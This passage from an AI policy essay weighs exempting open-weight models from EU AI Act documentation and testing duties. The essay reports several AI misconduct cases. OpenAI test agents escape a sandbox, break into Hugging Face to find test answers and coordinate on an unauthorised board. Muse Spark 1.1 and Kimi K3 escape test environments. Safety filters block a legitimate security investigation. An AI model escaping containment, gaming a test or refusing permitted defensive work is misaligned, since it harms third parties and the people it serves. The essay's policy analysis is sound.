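Most people who publish models are too small for the Index. If they write any documentation, it is usually a model card, a page that accompanies the download. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed the format as a short document with the model's intended uses and its test results, including results for different groups of people. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of 32,000 cards, found that fewer than half of the models on Hugging Face had one. By September 2026 about two thirds did, according to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026), but that count includes cards with no meaningful content.

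*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) rated whether 100 cards from Hugging Face covered each of 11 topics in detail, superficially or not at all. More than 90 per cent covered the architecture, the computing requirements and test scores. About 65 per cent mentioned safety tests and about 60 per cent mentioned bias, often without any detail. Only about 20 per cent had anything on interpretability, the study of how a model produces its answers. The paper's legal baseline was Annex IV, the documentation list for high-risk systems, so its figures don't measure compliance with Annex XI. But they fit the pattern in the Index that developers write most reliably about technical matters a competent downloader could check alone.

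The cards are also hard to search. Information on how to use the model, which developers must publish to qualify for the exemption, appeared under 97 different headings. Even popular models can have poor cards. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2025) found that an OpenAI image model with more than 5.8 million downloads had an almost empty card. Hugging Face staff had written the cards for two Microsoft models because Microsoft hadn't.

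An open-source exemption also requires a licence, and most models don't have one. Stalnaker and colleagues collected data on 760,460 models in July 2024 and found that 37.8 per cent declared a licence in a form that software can read. One researcher then searched the 100 most downloaded of the rest by hand and found a licence for only 16, nine of which required following a link to another website. The situation hasn't improved since then, as RedMonk's *hugging face licensing* (2026) reports that almost 70 per cent of models have no licence.

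Many models that do have a licence give only its name. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 4,077 models that their developers had labelled with MIT, Apache 2.0 or a similar licence. The full text of the licence was missing for 95.8 per cent of them, and only 3.2 per cent had both the text and a copyright notice. Jewitt and colleagues point out that the text contains the permission and its conditions, so without it users can't be sure what they may do, although a court might still treat the label as permission.

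These percentages overstate the problem because they weight every model equally. More than 5,600 models in Stalnaker and colleagues' data share the name "ppo-LunarLander-v2", and many of them are probably beginners' exercises. Most models on Hugging Face are presumably well below the Commission's compute threshold, so their developers have no documentation duties and don't need an exemption. But labels and model cards are a poor guide for regulators to who qualifies, so someone has to open the files to check.

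### What weights offer that documents can't

Documentation can't replace the outside tests that public weights allow, because it covers only what the developer chose to test and was willing to write down. Outside testers can also be sure that an open model stays the same between tests, whereas a company can update a closed model at any time. Nobel and colleagues point out that the company decides who gets access to a closed model and how much, and that everyone else has to rely on what it says about safety.

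Researchers can record which parts of a model are active while it produces an answer, change those parts, and see how the answer changes. They might learn, for example, whether the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones even when it answers both. The developer could not have documented this without doing the same research. A good outside test is also better evidence than the developer's own account of whether a model is biased or dangerous.

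However, someone has to study the weights, and outside researchers have little reason to do so for obscure models. A start-up that fine-tunes a model on court decisions is unlikely to employ an interpretability researcher. If a thousand companies download the same model, each may have to investigate the weights to discover a weakness that the developer could have documented in one sentence.

Outside testing also depends on information that isn't in the weights. A model that has seen the test questions during training can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. To rule this out, a tester needs to know how much the training data overlaps with the test. None of the 13 companies in the Index adequately disclosed this, not even IBM. Better documentation of the training data would make outside tests of open models more reliable.

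### Which duties to lift

The argument justifies most of the waiver for the documents that companies receive. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish architecture and usage information that already covers most of what these documents would contain, so a separate document would add little. The main thing missing is an account of the training data. The public summary covers some of that, but it does not replace details of how the developer selected and filtered the data, which a company making a medical product, for example, might well need.

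The waiver for documents meant for the authorities is much harder to defend on grounds of transparency. Apart from the architecture and the basic description, these documents mostly cover training and testing, which the AI Office can't reconstruct from downloaded weights. Protecting trade secrets isn't a good reason for the waiver either, because the AI Office sees the documents only on request and the developer doesn't have to publish them. Under the waiver, a large company can publish its weights, keep its training methods secret from the public and have no documentation of them to show the regulator.

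Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Unbundling AI Openness*, criticise the Act for giving developers relief without requiring transparency about datasets. They overlook the training summary, but their broader point is sound. They divide an AI system into components such as computing power, data, source code, weights and operating records, and argue that each can be more or less open regardless of the others. A law that treats the whole model as either open or closed will excuse some developers from documenting things they have kept secret.

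A drafter could avoid this by waiving the duties item by item, so that a developer doesn't have to document for the regulator anything it has already published in usable form. A university that releases its data, training code and test results would have almost nothing left to write. A company that releases only weights and a usage guide would still have to record where its data came from, how it trained and tested the model, and how much computing power and energy that took. Each disclosure would spare the developer some paperwork, whereas under the present exemption a developer that already qualifies doesn't reduce its paperwork by publishing more.

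## Weighing what research, competition and defence gain

Transparency justifies only part of the EU's waiver. Supporters of the exemption can also argue that the law should avoid discouraging open models because they are so useful. There is decent evidence that open models are useful, but much less that they need the exemption.

### Why people choose open models

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments written between March 2023 and January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. Many users wanted control. Some had built software that broke when a company updated the commercial model behind it without telling them. Others wanted privacy, including one who used language models in therapy and had to keep patients' information off other companies' servers. Users also complained that refusals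 got in the way of writing horror stories and erotica.

The evidence on cost is mixed. One user calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, against $400 from the cheapest online service. That leaves out the price of the computer. Another user calculated that a machine with Apple's M4 chips would have to run nonstop at full capacity for six years before it worked out cheaper than using OpenAI's models. People without the hardware can still save money, because any cloud company can offer an open model and compete on price.

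The study covers enthusiasts, so it can't show how common these motives are. Even the enthusiasts found open models hard to install and worse than closed ones at handling many languages. But some of the same benefits matter to professionals. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers open models important for analysing sensitive data, for regulated work and for authorised security testing. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a rescue drone can't wait for an answer from a distant data centre and must keep working when the connection fails.

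Lee and colleagues also list some research results that depended on access to weights: fine-tuning methods that make models safer, the discovery of weaknesses in safeguards, and techniques for running models faster. They also mention audits of training data, which require the developer to publish the data as well as the weights. They cite an objection that even a completely open release does little to spread research and development, because the work still takes a data centre's worth of computing power.

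Open models might also slow innovation. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argues that they discourage investment in the most advanced models, because a company will hesitate to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training if customers can soon download something almost as good. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* replies that this view is wrong about how markets create value, and favours a mix of open and closed models. Both effects seem plausible, and it is unclear which is larger.

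### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by running commands and reacting to the results, broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. They turned out to belong to OpenAI, which was measuring how well several of its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype (OpenAI, 2026). It had reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters that its customers face.

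The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a server for installing software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and worked their way to a computer with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test.

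Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. Its summary, which Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), counts about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents first took over an unsecured server on another company's cloud and used it as a base. From there they exploited two flaws in the software that Hugging Face uses to process datasets. One gave them access keys and source code, and the other let them run their own code. They then reached the internal network, but the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seem to be connected with the test.

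*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the actions failed, and that the agents ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board.

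Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of language models that sift its security alerts. Its staff then had to work out from a log of more than 17,000 events what the intruders had done. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent the material to commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which they ran on Hugging Face's own computers. They finished in hours what would usually take days, and the stolen access keys in the log never left the company's systems.

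The first disclosure didn't name the commercial models. The technical report, in a passage quoted by Brookings, identified them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable and stated that they refused "a large part of that work", so they presumably did some of it. The Stack reports that when Anthropic re-released Fable on 30 June, it had deliberately set the filters to block some hacking-related requests that were probably harmless.

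This is a very clear example of an open model helping a defender. The need was urgent, the closed models mostly refused, and the open one did what was needed. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already using them for the investigation when the two companies made contact.

Still, an open model isn't the only possible remedy. After the attack, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved security teams access to its models for defence. If Hugging Face had joined such a programme earlier, it might not have needed GLM-5.2. But it would have had to send its stolen keys to an outside company, quite possibly OpenAI, whose models had stolen them.

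The incident doesn't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers, who can also download GLM-5.2. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. But keeping the weights of OpenAI's models private didn't prevent this attack. Forlini, citing Reuters, writes that OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

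### The letter of 24 July

Eight days after that first disclosure, a group of technology companies published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Washington was then debating whether to restrict Chinese open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. The letter had about 25 signatories at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270.

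The letter's signatories argue that open weights let organisations use cheap, specialised models for routine work and pay for the most advanced ones only when they need them. They say customers can also keep their data to themselves and avoid depending on a single supplier. On security, they point out that closed models can also be breached, or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

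The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But it argues that governments shouldn't respond by prohibiting open weights.

It contains no figures and cites no studies, so it is better evidence of what the industry wants than of what open models achieve. Many of the signatories would profit from more open models. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell the chips that run them, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers. The letter names universities among the beneficiaries, but no university is on the list of signatories. (A few non-profits are, such as Mozilla and the research group EleutherAI.)

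Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading laboratory that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Three days after the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) summarises both. Anthropic denies wanting a ban but wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Amodei also doubts that defenders will always keep up. He worries that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells access to closed models.

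A drafter may be struck by how little of this dispute concerns the duties that the EU waives. The letter never mentions technical documentation or representatives. A company could agree with all of it and still think that Meta should tell the AI Office how it trained its models.

### Would restrictions push users out of sight?

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open models can make AI less safe if users have no supervised alternative. Few countries have the computers to train an advanced model, so the others either download one or depend on a foreign service. If they can't download one legally, Gomes expects them to turn to unofficial channels or to providers outside Western regulation, where oversight is minimal. Some forum users in Lee and colleagues' study similarly predicted that if Hugging Face could no longer offer a model, people would get it from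 anonymous file-sharing networks, with less reason to trust the files.

Gomes supports this with evidence from related fields. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past export controls. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited. These examples show that people get around bans, but they involve chips and public AI tools rather than forbidden open models.

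This is a serious argument against banning downloads, but it does little to support waiving paperwork. A developer required to record how much electricity training took can still keep the model on Hugging Face. Users would have to look elsewhere only if the paperwork made the developer stop offering the model, and they might well then switch to one whose developer ignores EU law.

### Gains from openness and gains from exemption

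The benefits of open models count in favour of an exemption only if developers would otherwise have kept those models private. Let V be what a developer expects to gain by publishing a model, after every cost except that of the waived duties. Let C be the cost of those duties, including staff time, legal advice and the risk of a fine for getting something wrong. With the exemption, the developer publishes if V is positive. Without it, the developer publishes only if V is greater than C. The exemption therefore changes the decision only when

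0 < V < C.

For a model in this range, everything that users, researchers and defenders gain from the release is a benefit of the exemption. If V is greater than C, they would have had the model anyway, and the exemption only saves the developer money.

GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face because Z.ai had published it. This supports the EU's exemption only if Z.ai would otherwise have kept the model private to avoid writing two sets of documents, and nothing about the incident suggests that. Nor does the incident support the reported American exemption, since a voluntary review of up to 30 days would hardly stop a release.

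People also get many of these benefits from models that don't qualify for the EU's exemption. Some of the forum users were happy with Meta's Llama models despite their restrictive licence, because its commercial limits were far above anything they expected to earn. A downloaded Llama model is just as private as one under an MIT licence.

Brookings warns that rules penalising open models would hand leadership in the field to other countries. That may be true of rules aimed at open models, but removing an exemption only gives open developers the same documentation duties as closed ones. Those duties would still do more harm to developers without paying customers.

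The formula is a little too strict, because a duty can do harm without stopping a release. It can delay a model, lead the developer to withhold it from Europe, or use up money meant for the next model. A drafter should count these losses too, although most are smaller than the loss of a whole model.

### Have the duties stopped any releases?

GitHub's warning of a chilling effect was a prediction by a company that hosts open-source projects. The obvious first evidence of what developers have actually done is Meta's exclusion of EU users from the multimodal Llama 4 models.

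The waived duties are an unlikely explanation for this. They apply to text-only models as much as to multimodal ones, so they don't explain why Meta singled out models that handle images. The exemption couldn't have helped in any case, because Meta's licence doesn't qualify. Meta could have dropped the disqualifying clauses, but it kept them. (It wrote the licence before the Commission published its guidelines, so this is only weak evidence that Meta places little value on the exemption.)

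Stability AI's withdrawal of two older image generators, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, ahead of the AI Act looks more like a loss caused by regulation, but anyone drafting an exemption would need to know which duty caused it. If it was the training summary or one of the bans on sexual images, which also apply to open developers, waiving technical documentation did not help the company. The case would then support changing the duties that legislators kept for open developers.

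IBM publishes its models' weights and still came first in the transparency index, disclosing much that the exemption would have let it leave undocumented. This is evidence that openness and documentation can go together. But IBM has far more legal staff than most laboratories, so its example is weak evidence of what small developers can do.

Developers have also kept releasing open models under the duties that remain. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, just after the requirements for a copyright policy and a training summary took effect. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to The Stack, it was the largest open-weight model to date, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its training may have passed the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, in which case Moonshot had the full set of duties. But the Commission couldn't yet impose fines at the time of either release, so developers may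 have worried less about the law than they do now.

None of these cases clearly involves a model that the waived duties would have stopped. Such models may still exist, because people notice when a company withdraws a famous model but not when a small laboratory quietly decides not to publish one.

### Small developers and large companies

A rough calculation shows how much the developer's size matters. Suppose that a data-centre chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10²³ FLOP, about the size at which the EU's duties begin, then takes

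10²³ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds

of chip time. That is about 69,000 hours, spread over many chips, and costs about $140,000. If the waived documents cost $20,000 to prepare, they add 14 per cent to the bill. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs a hundred times as much, about $14 million, and the same documents add 0.14 per cent. The $20,000 is a guess, and a large developer's documents would probably be longer. But even if they cost ten times as much, they would add only 1.4 per cent. Salaries and failed experiments, which the calculation leaves out, would make the share smaller still.

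Most university models are trained with less than 10²³ FLOP, so they have no duties to waive. The argument therefore works best for the fairly narrow group of non-profits, small companies and larger academic projects whose models fall between the two thresholds. These developers may gain little from publishing except reputation. Without the exemption, the person who trains the models may also have to write the documents, and the possible fines could frighten developers more than the writing. Some could quite plausibly stop publishing.

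A large company usually publishes a model because it expects to profit in some other way. Members of r/LocalLLaMA pointed out that a company can give a model away to increase demand for the products that go with it, and that Meta gained an early advantage from the many projects people built on Llama. A company with such plans is unlikely to drop them over some documentation it could write from its own records.

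A company might stop releasing open models if its cautious legal department sees no reason to risk a large fine for a product that earns nothing directly. But the exemption removes only part of that risk, since the remaining duties carry the same fines.

A drafter who wants to protect open research could therefore limit the waiver to developers below a certain revenue. California's law already has a revenue limit of $500 million, though the limit for this purpose could be much lower. It should apply to the revenue of the whole corporate group, because otherwise a large company could get the waiver by publishing its models through a small subsidiary. A start-up that outgrows the limit should get perhaps a year to write the documents, so that it doesn't have to stop publishing in the meantime.

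## Deciding what a developer can be asked to do before losing control

A revenue limit addresses the cost of the duties, but not the objection that no open developer, however rich, can carry out duties for a model it no longer controls.

### The argument from lack of control

Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The law should not require people to do what they cannot do.
2. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot monitor, repair or recall the copies that other people hold.
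3. So the law should not impose duties on the developer of an open model.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step, and the second is true. But together they support only the narrower conclusion that the law shouldn't order the developer to monitor, repair or recall other people's copies. They don't apply to what the developer does before publication, when it still has the only copy.

A developer who releases a model's weights chooses to give up control over the copies people download. Ordering the developer to recall or change those copies later is pointless because it can't, but it is still reasonable to ask it to check the model for dangers before release.

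dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source publishing software Drupal, starts from much the same principle but doesn't conclude that developers should have no duties. Buytaert is a firm supporter of open weights. He holds model developers responsible for training, testing and the decision to release, companies that build products for what the model can access and do, and users for deliberate misuse.

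### Control at each stage

The table applies this principle to the life of an open model.

| Stage | What the developer controls | Duties that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing data | Which material goes in and which stays out | Respect copyright, record sources, filter out hazardous material |
| Training | Computing power, methods, trained-in refusals, access to the weights | Record compute and energy, notify the regulator of a very large model, guard the weights against theft |
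| Testing | Which versions to test, how hard, and who does it | Test for dangerous abilities, including in altered versions; admit outside testers |
| Deciding to release | Whether, when and in what form to publish | Assess the risks in writing, allow time for a review, hold the model back if it is too dangerous |
| Publishing | The files, licence, documentation and choice of host | Describe the model accurately, include the licence text, give an address for reporting problems |
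| After release | Its own service, its own web pages and future versions, but not other people's copies | Receive reports, publish warnings and corrections, report known incidents, shut down dangerous copies on its own servers |

Some of these duties can start before a model exists. The European Commission expects developers to estimate training compute before the main training run begins, because they already have to plan and reserve the computers in advance.

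After releasing an open model, a developer can't force anyone to install a corrected version, but it can publish one and explain what was wrong with the old one. A rule that exempts open developers from every duty after release would also excuse a company that hears of a serious flaw and keeps quiet about it.

### California's shutdown duty

California legislators faced this problem when they wrote the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill covered open and closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

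Under the bill, a developer couldn't start training a model until it was able to carry out a "full shutdown". Legislators limited a full shutdown to training, to models the developer controlled and to derivatives it controlled, because nobody could have legally published a large model if they had to be able to switch off every copy in the world. An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so the developer didn't have to switch off a copy on a stranger's computer. The duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours had a similar limit for derivatives.

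The duties before release went much further. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative, even one the developer didn't control, would cause or materially enable such harm. Its testing procedure also had to cover later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

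This division follows the developer's control quite closely. It was still harder on open developers, who would have had to predict what strangers might do with their models for years, while the developer of a closed model could correct a wrong prediction. But that extra difficulty comes from the decision to publish. The bill also limited how much the developer had to predict. It did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and someone who fine-tuned a covered model on a very large scale became the developer of a new one.

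### Stewards in the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to design their products securely and supply security updates. Open-source projects feared that the same duties would apply to code they gave away, so legislators created a separate category, the open-source software steward. A steward is an organisation, typically a foundation, that gives long-term support to open-source software intended for commercial use but is not its manufacturer.

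Stewards have light duties. They must have a written cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and the reporting of flaws, and they must cooperate with the authorities on request. If they take part in developing the software, they must also report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Authorities can't fine them for breaking these rules. Under the Act as adopted, the reporting duties start in September 2026 and most of the others in December 2027.

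Buytaert describes how Drupal handles security flaws. When someone privately reports a flaw, Drupal's security team keeps it quiet while volunteers prepare a fix. The team then publishes the fix with a warning and tells website owners to upgrade. None of this requires control over anyone's copy of the software, so it would be a sensible model for an AI developer's duties after release.

Steward duties are useful against accidental flaws in AI models, such as a medical model that gets a dosage wrong, but do little about deliberate misuse. Website owners install Drupal's fix because the flaw puts their own sites at risk, whereas someone who uses a language model to write malware has no reason to replace it with a version that refuses.

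The steward category also excludes manufacturers. A company that trains a model and publishes it under its own name is more like a manufacturer than like a foundation that looks after other people's code. If a drafter gave such a company only the steward's duties, the company would not have to test or assess its model, although it is able to do both.

### What the EU's Code of Practice asks of open releases

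Developers of models with systemic risk, open or closed, have duties before and after release. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies that choose to sign it can meet them. The European Commission lists OpenAI and Mistral AI, which both publish open models, among the signatories. Meta is not on the list, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties.

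The Code has no separate clause on open releases, and a reader has to put the rules together from different parts of it.

Most of the rules that matter apply before release. The Code's definition of a model generally includes versions with few or no safeguards. Signatories must be at least as good at drawing out a model's dangerous abilities as the people likely to misuse it, and they are supposed to use fine-tuning, among other techniques. Safeguards must withstand fine-tuning attacks, given how the company plans to distribute the model. A developer could hardly justify relying on refusals alone for a model that anyone can download.

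A signatory can then proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. The margin has to allow for people disabling the safeguards and for the model becoming more capable after the assessment. If the risks are too high, the signatory must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary. An open developer can delete its own upload but can't recall the copies, so it has to get the decision right before publishing the weights. The Code suggests reducing the danger of a mistake by offering the model as a service first and publishing the weights later.

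After release, signatories must keep monitoring the model, but they can do this without watching users. The Code's examples include searching software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of how people use the model, paying outsiders who find flaws, and setting up anonymous reporting channels. An open developer can do all of these. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two to 15 days depending on the harm, start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A developer must look for these incidents in sources such as news and police reports, but it doesn't have to know what people do with the model on their own computers.

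Signatories must also give independent testers free access to the model, unless it is no riskier than an earlier, safe one. Publishing the weights provides some of this access, but the testers should also get the version with the fewest safeguards, which the developer may not have published. The duty to protect the weights against theft ends when the developer publishes them.

It is less clear when the monitoring should stop. Under the Code, it lasts until the model is no longer available on the market. A company can retire a closed model by switching it off, but copies of an open one may circulate for years after the developer deletes the model's page. A drafter could avoid the problem by setting a fixed period, say three years from the developer's last official upload.

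Two points in the European Commission's guidelines also help with open models. A developer can't avoid systemic-risk status by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe. This is sensible when users may remove those safeguards. The Commission also accepts that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen a change in systemic risk if someone modifies the model using more than a third of the original training compute.

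### Muse Spark and the American review

In the United States, officials reportedly left open-weight models out of the voluntary review of frontier models. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that this was a mistake. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks banning open models would be a terrible idea. But he regards publishing the weights as a separate business decision that doesn't change a company's responsibility to reduce the model's risks first. He argues that any reason for the government to supervise the safety of closed models applies to open ones too.

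MacCarthy's main example is a pair of models from Meta. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* announced the first, a closed model, on 9 July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because Irregular, the company running the test, had misconfigured something. The model then altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after customers got access to the model. By then Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that it makes no sense to exempt version 1.2 from the testing that version 1.1 needed just because people would be able to download it.

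The example fits his argument well because the accident happened during a kind of test that open models also have to go through, and had nothing to do with whether the public could download the model. MacCarthy adds that Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment, according to security researchers, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems. The Muse Spark incident also shows that a review can itself cause harm if its test of hacking ability is badly run.

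On 15 October, two months after MacCarthy's article, Meta published the weights under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that it is the same model. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it has 816 billion parameters and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Because the weights would be public, Meta gave the model additional safety training. It also tested for the most severe risks and concluded that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's own safety framework.

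Meta did much of the work that a review would involve, which makes it hard to argue that open developers can't do it. But Meta also set the thresholds and decided whether the model met them. It published detailed results with the weights, but the full evaluation report was still to come. A late report is a bigger problem for an open model than for a closed one, because by then the company can't reverse the decision that the report is supposed to justify.

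A government review would probably have fitted into Meta's schedule for releasing Muse Spark 1.2. On 10 August, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reported that Meta would give developers access to the model. The weights came out 66 days later, and the American review takes up to 30 days.

Meta's other models show a practical problem with exempting open models from testing. In September the company would not say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*), and it is keeping its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). A company may therefore not have decided whether a model will be open when the tests are due. If a plan to publish is enough for the exemption, the company can skip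 testing and then change its mind. If the exemption depends on actual publication, nobody knows whether it applies until the time for testing has passed. A drafter can avoid both problems by basing the duty to test on how capable the model is.

### Is it pointless to review safeguards that users can remove?

The usual objection to MacCarthy's proposal is that a review would examine the wrong model. Officials might approve a model that refuses dangerous requests, and a week later someone could be using a version that no longer refuses anything. MacCarthy says people can sometimes remove an open model's safeguards in minutes. He describes how one such altered model answered when Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked it how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic.

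MacCarthy replies that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning the models or training another model on their outputs. He thinks the possibility of removal doesn't excuse developers from installing safeguards. His reply is only partly convincing, because the developer of a closed model can inspect a customer's fine-tuning examples and close the account.

Both SB 1047 and the Code of Practice offer a better reply, which is that reviewers can test the model after altering it as other people could. They can remove the refusals, fine-tune the model on material about the relevant danger, connect it to the tools an attacker would use, and then measure what it can do. OpenAI did something similar before it published gpt-oss-120b. If the altered model still gives a would-be attacker little useful help, it doesn't matter much that the refusals are easy to remove.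 If it gives a lot of help, the developer learns this while it can still withhold the model or retrain it without the hazardous material.

This also changes what the reviewers look for. Yoon's example shows that the altered model answered, but not whether the answer would have worked. A review has to establish whether it would, which takes experts and possibly classified information. Governments can provide these more easily than most laboratories can.

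Such a review can still miss dangerous modifications. If the reviewers try ten, they find the most dangerous of those ten, while the people who download the model may try thousands. Better fine-tuning methods and tools will also appear after the review. The review therefore gives a minimum estimate of the danger, and an open model needs a wider safety margin than a closed one, which the developer can test again and restrict later. The objection is a good reason not to treat an open model's refusals as grounds for approval, but it doesn't justify skipping the review.

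Even a good review achieves little if nobody acts on a bad result. MacCarthy accepts this and wants to ban models that fail review, with hosts and cloud companies helping to enforce the ban. A voluntary review might still help without a ban, because it would give the government up to 30 days to warn the operators of vulnerable systems before attackers got the model.

### When a step can't be undone

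Supporters of the exemption treat the loss of control as a reason to ask less of open developers. It could also be a reason for developers to take more care before releasing a model, since they can't undo the release.

A simple calculation shows why. Let p be the probability that a model has a serious danger nobody has noticed, and q the probability that a test would find it. Let h be the harm the danger would cause each month, beyond what people could already do with existing models, and L the number of months it would last. Testing also has a cost. If it delays the release by d months, and users would have gained b a month from the model, the test is worth doing when

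p × q × h × L > b × d.

L depends heavily on how the developer releases the model. With a closed model, L lasts until the developer notices the problem and fixes or withdraws the model, while with an open one it lasts until people stop using the copies. If L is one month for a closed model and 24 months for an open one, the same test prevents 24 times as much expected harm for the open model. These numbers are invented, but L will nearly always be longer for the open model, so a longer delay can be worthwhile before an open release.

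The formula also shows that the argument fails when people can already download an equally capable model, because h is then close to zero and it hardly matters how long the new one stays in circulation. Similarly, the Code of Practice's security rules don't require a developer to protect a model that is less capable than one already available for download.

Buytaert calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting an open release, but he would rarely let a government block one. He would require clear evidence that the model makes catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other existing tools do. He would also require clear evidence that blocking the release would reduce the danger, not just move it to another country or distribution channel. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open model had crossed this line, though he thought one eventually would.

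Another answer is that caution can also have irreversible effects. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg argues that safety depends on a balance of power, and rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. If a few companies or governments kept the best models to themselves for years, they might gain power that nobody could later take away. This is a serious objection to a permanent ban, or to a review that only the largest companies could afford to pass. It is a much weaker objection to a month of testing, after which a developer can publish any model that passes.

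The two sides disagree mainly about who must prove what before a release. Under Buytaert's rule, a developer can release a model that nobody has tested, because there is no clear evidence against it. Advocates of precaution would hold it back until the developer had shown that the risk was acceptable, as the Code of Practice requires for the most capable models. But Buytaert applies his strict conditions only to blocking a release, and he expects developers to test their models. His rule depends on those tests, since a government could hardly have clear evidence about an unpublished model that nobody had examined.

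## Testing whether safeguards survive modification

How much a regulator can rely on pre-release tests depends on how hard a model's safeguards are to remove and what the model can do without them.

A larger budget can raise, but never lower, the greatest harmful ability an attacker can get out of a published model, because a rich attacker can do anything a poor one can. Testing the model exactly as published measures that ability only for an attacker with no budget. To judge misuse, a regulator needs to know how much harmful ability attackers can get with the budgets they actually have, which range from nothing to whatever a government will pay.

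### Two tests of GLM-5.2

In 2026 two organisations tested how readily GLM-5.2, the Chinese open model that helped Hugging Face investigate the July intrusion, refuses dangerous requests. The non-profit SaferAI gave it hacking tasks, and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relies on reporting by TechCrunch. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in both hacking and biology.

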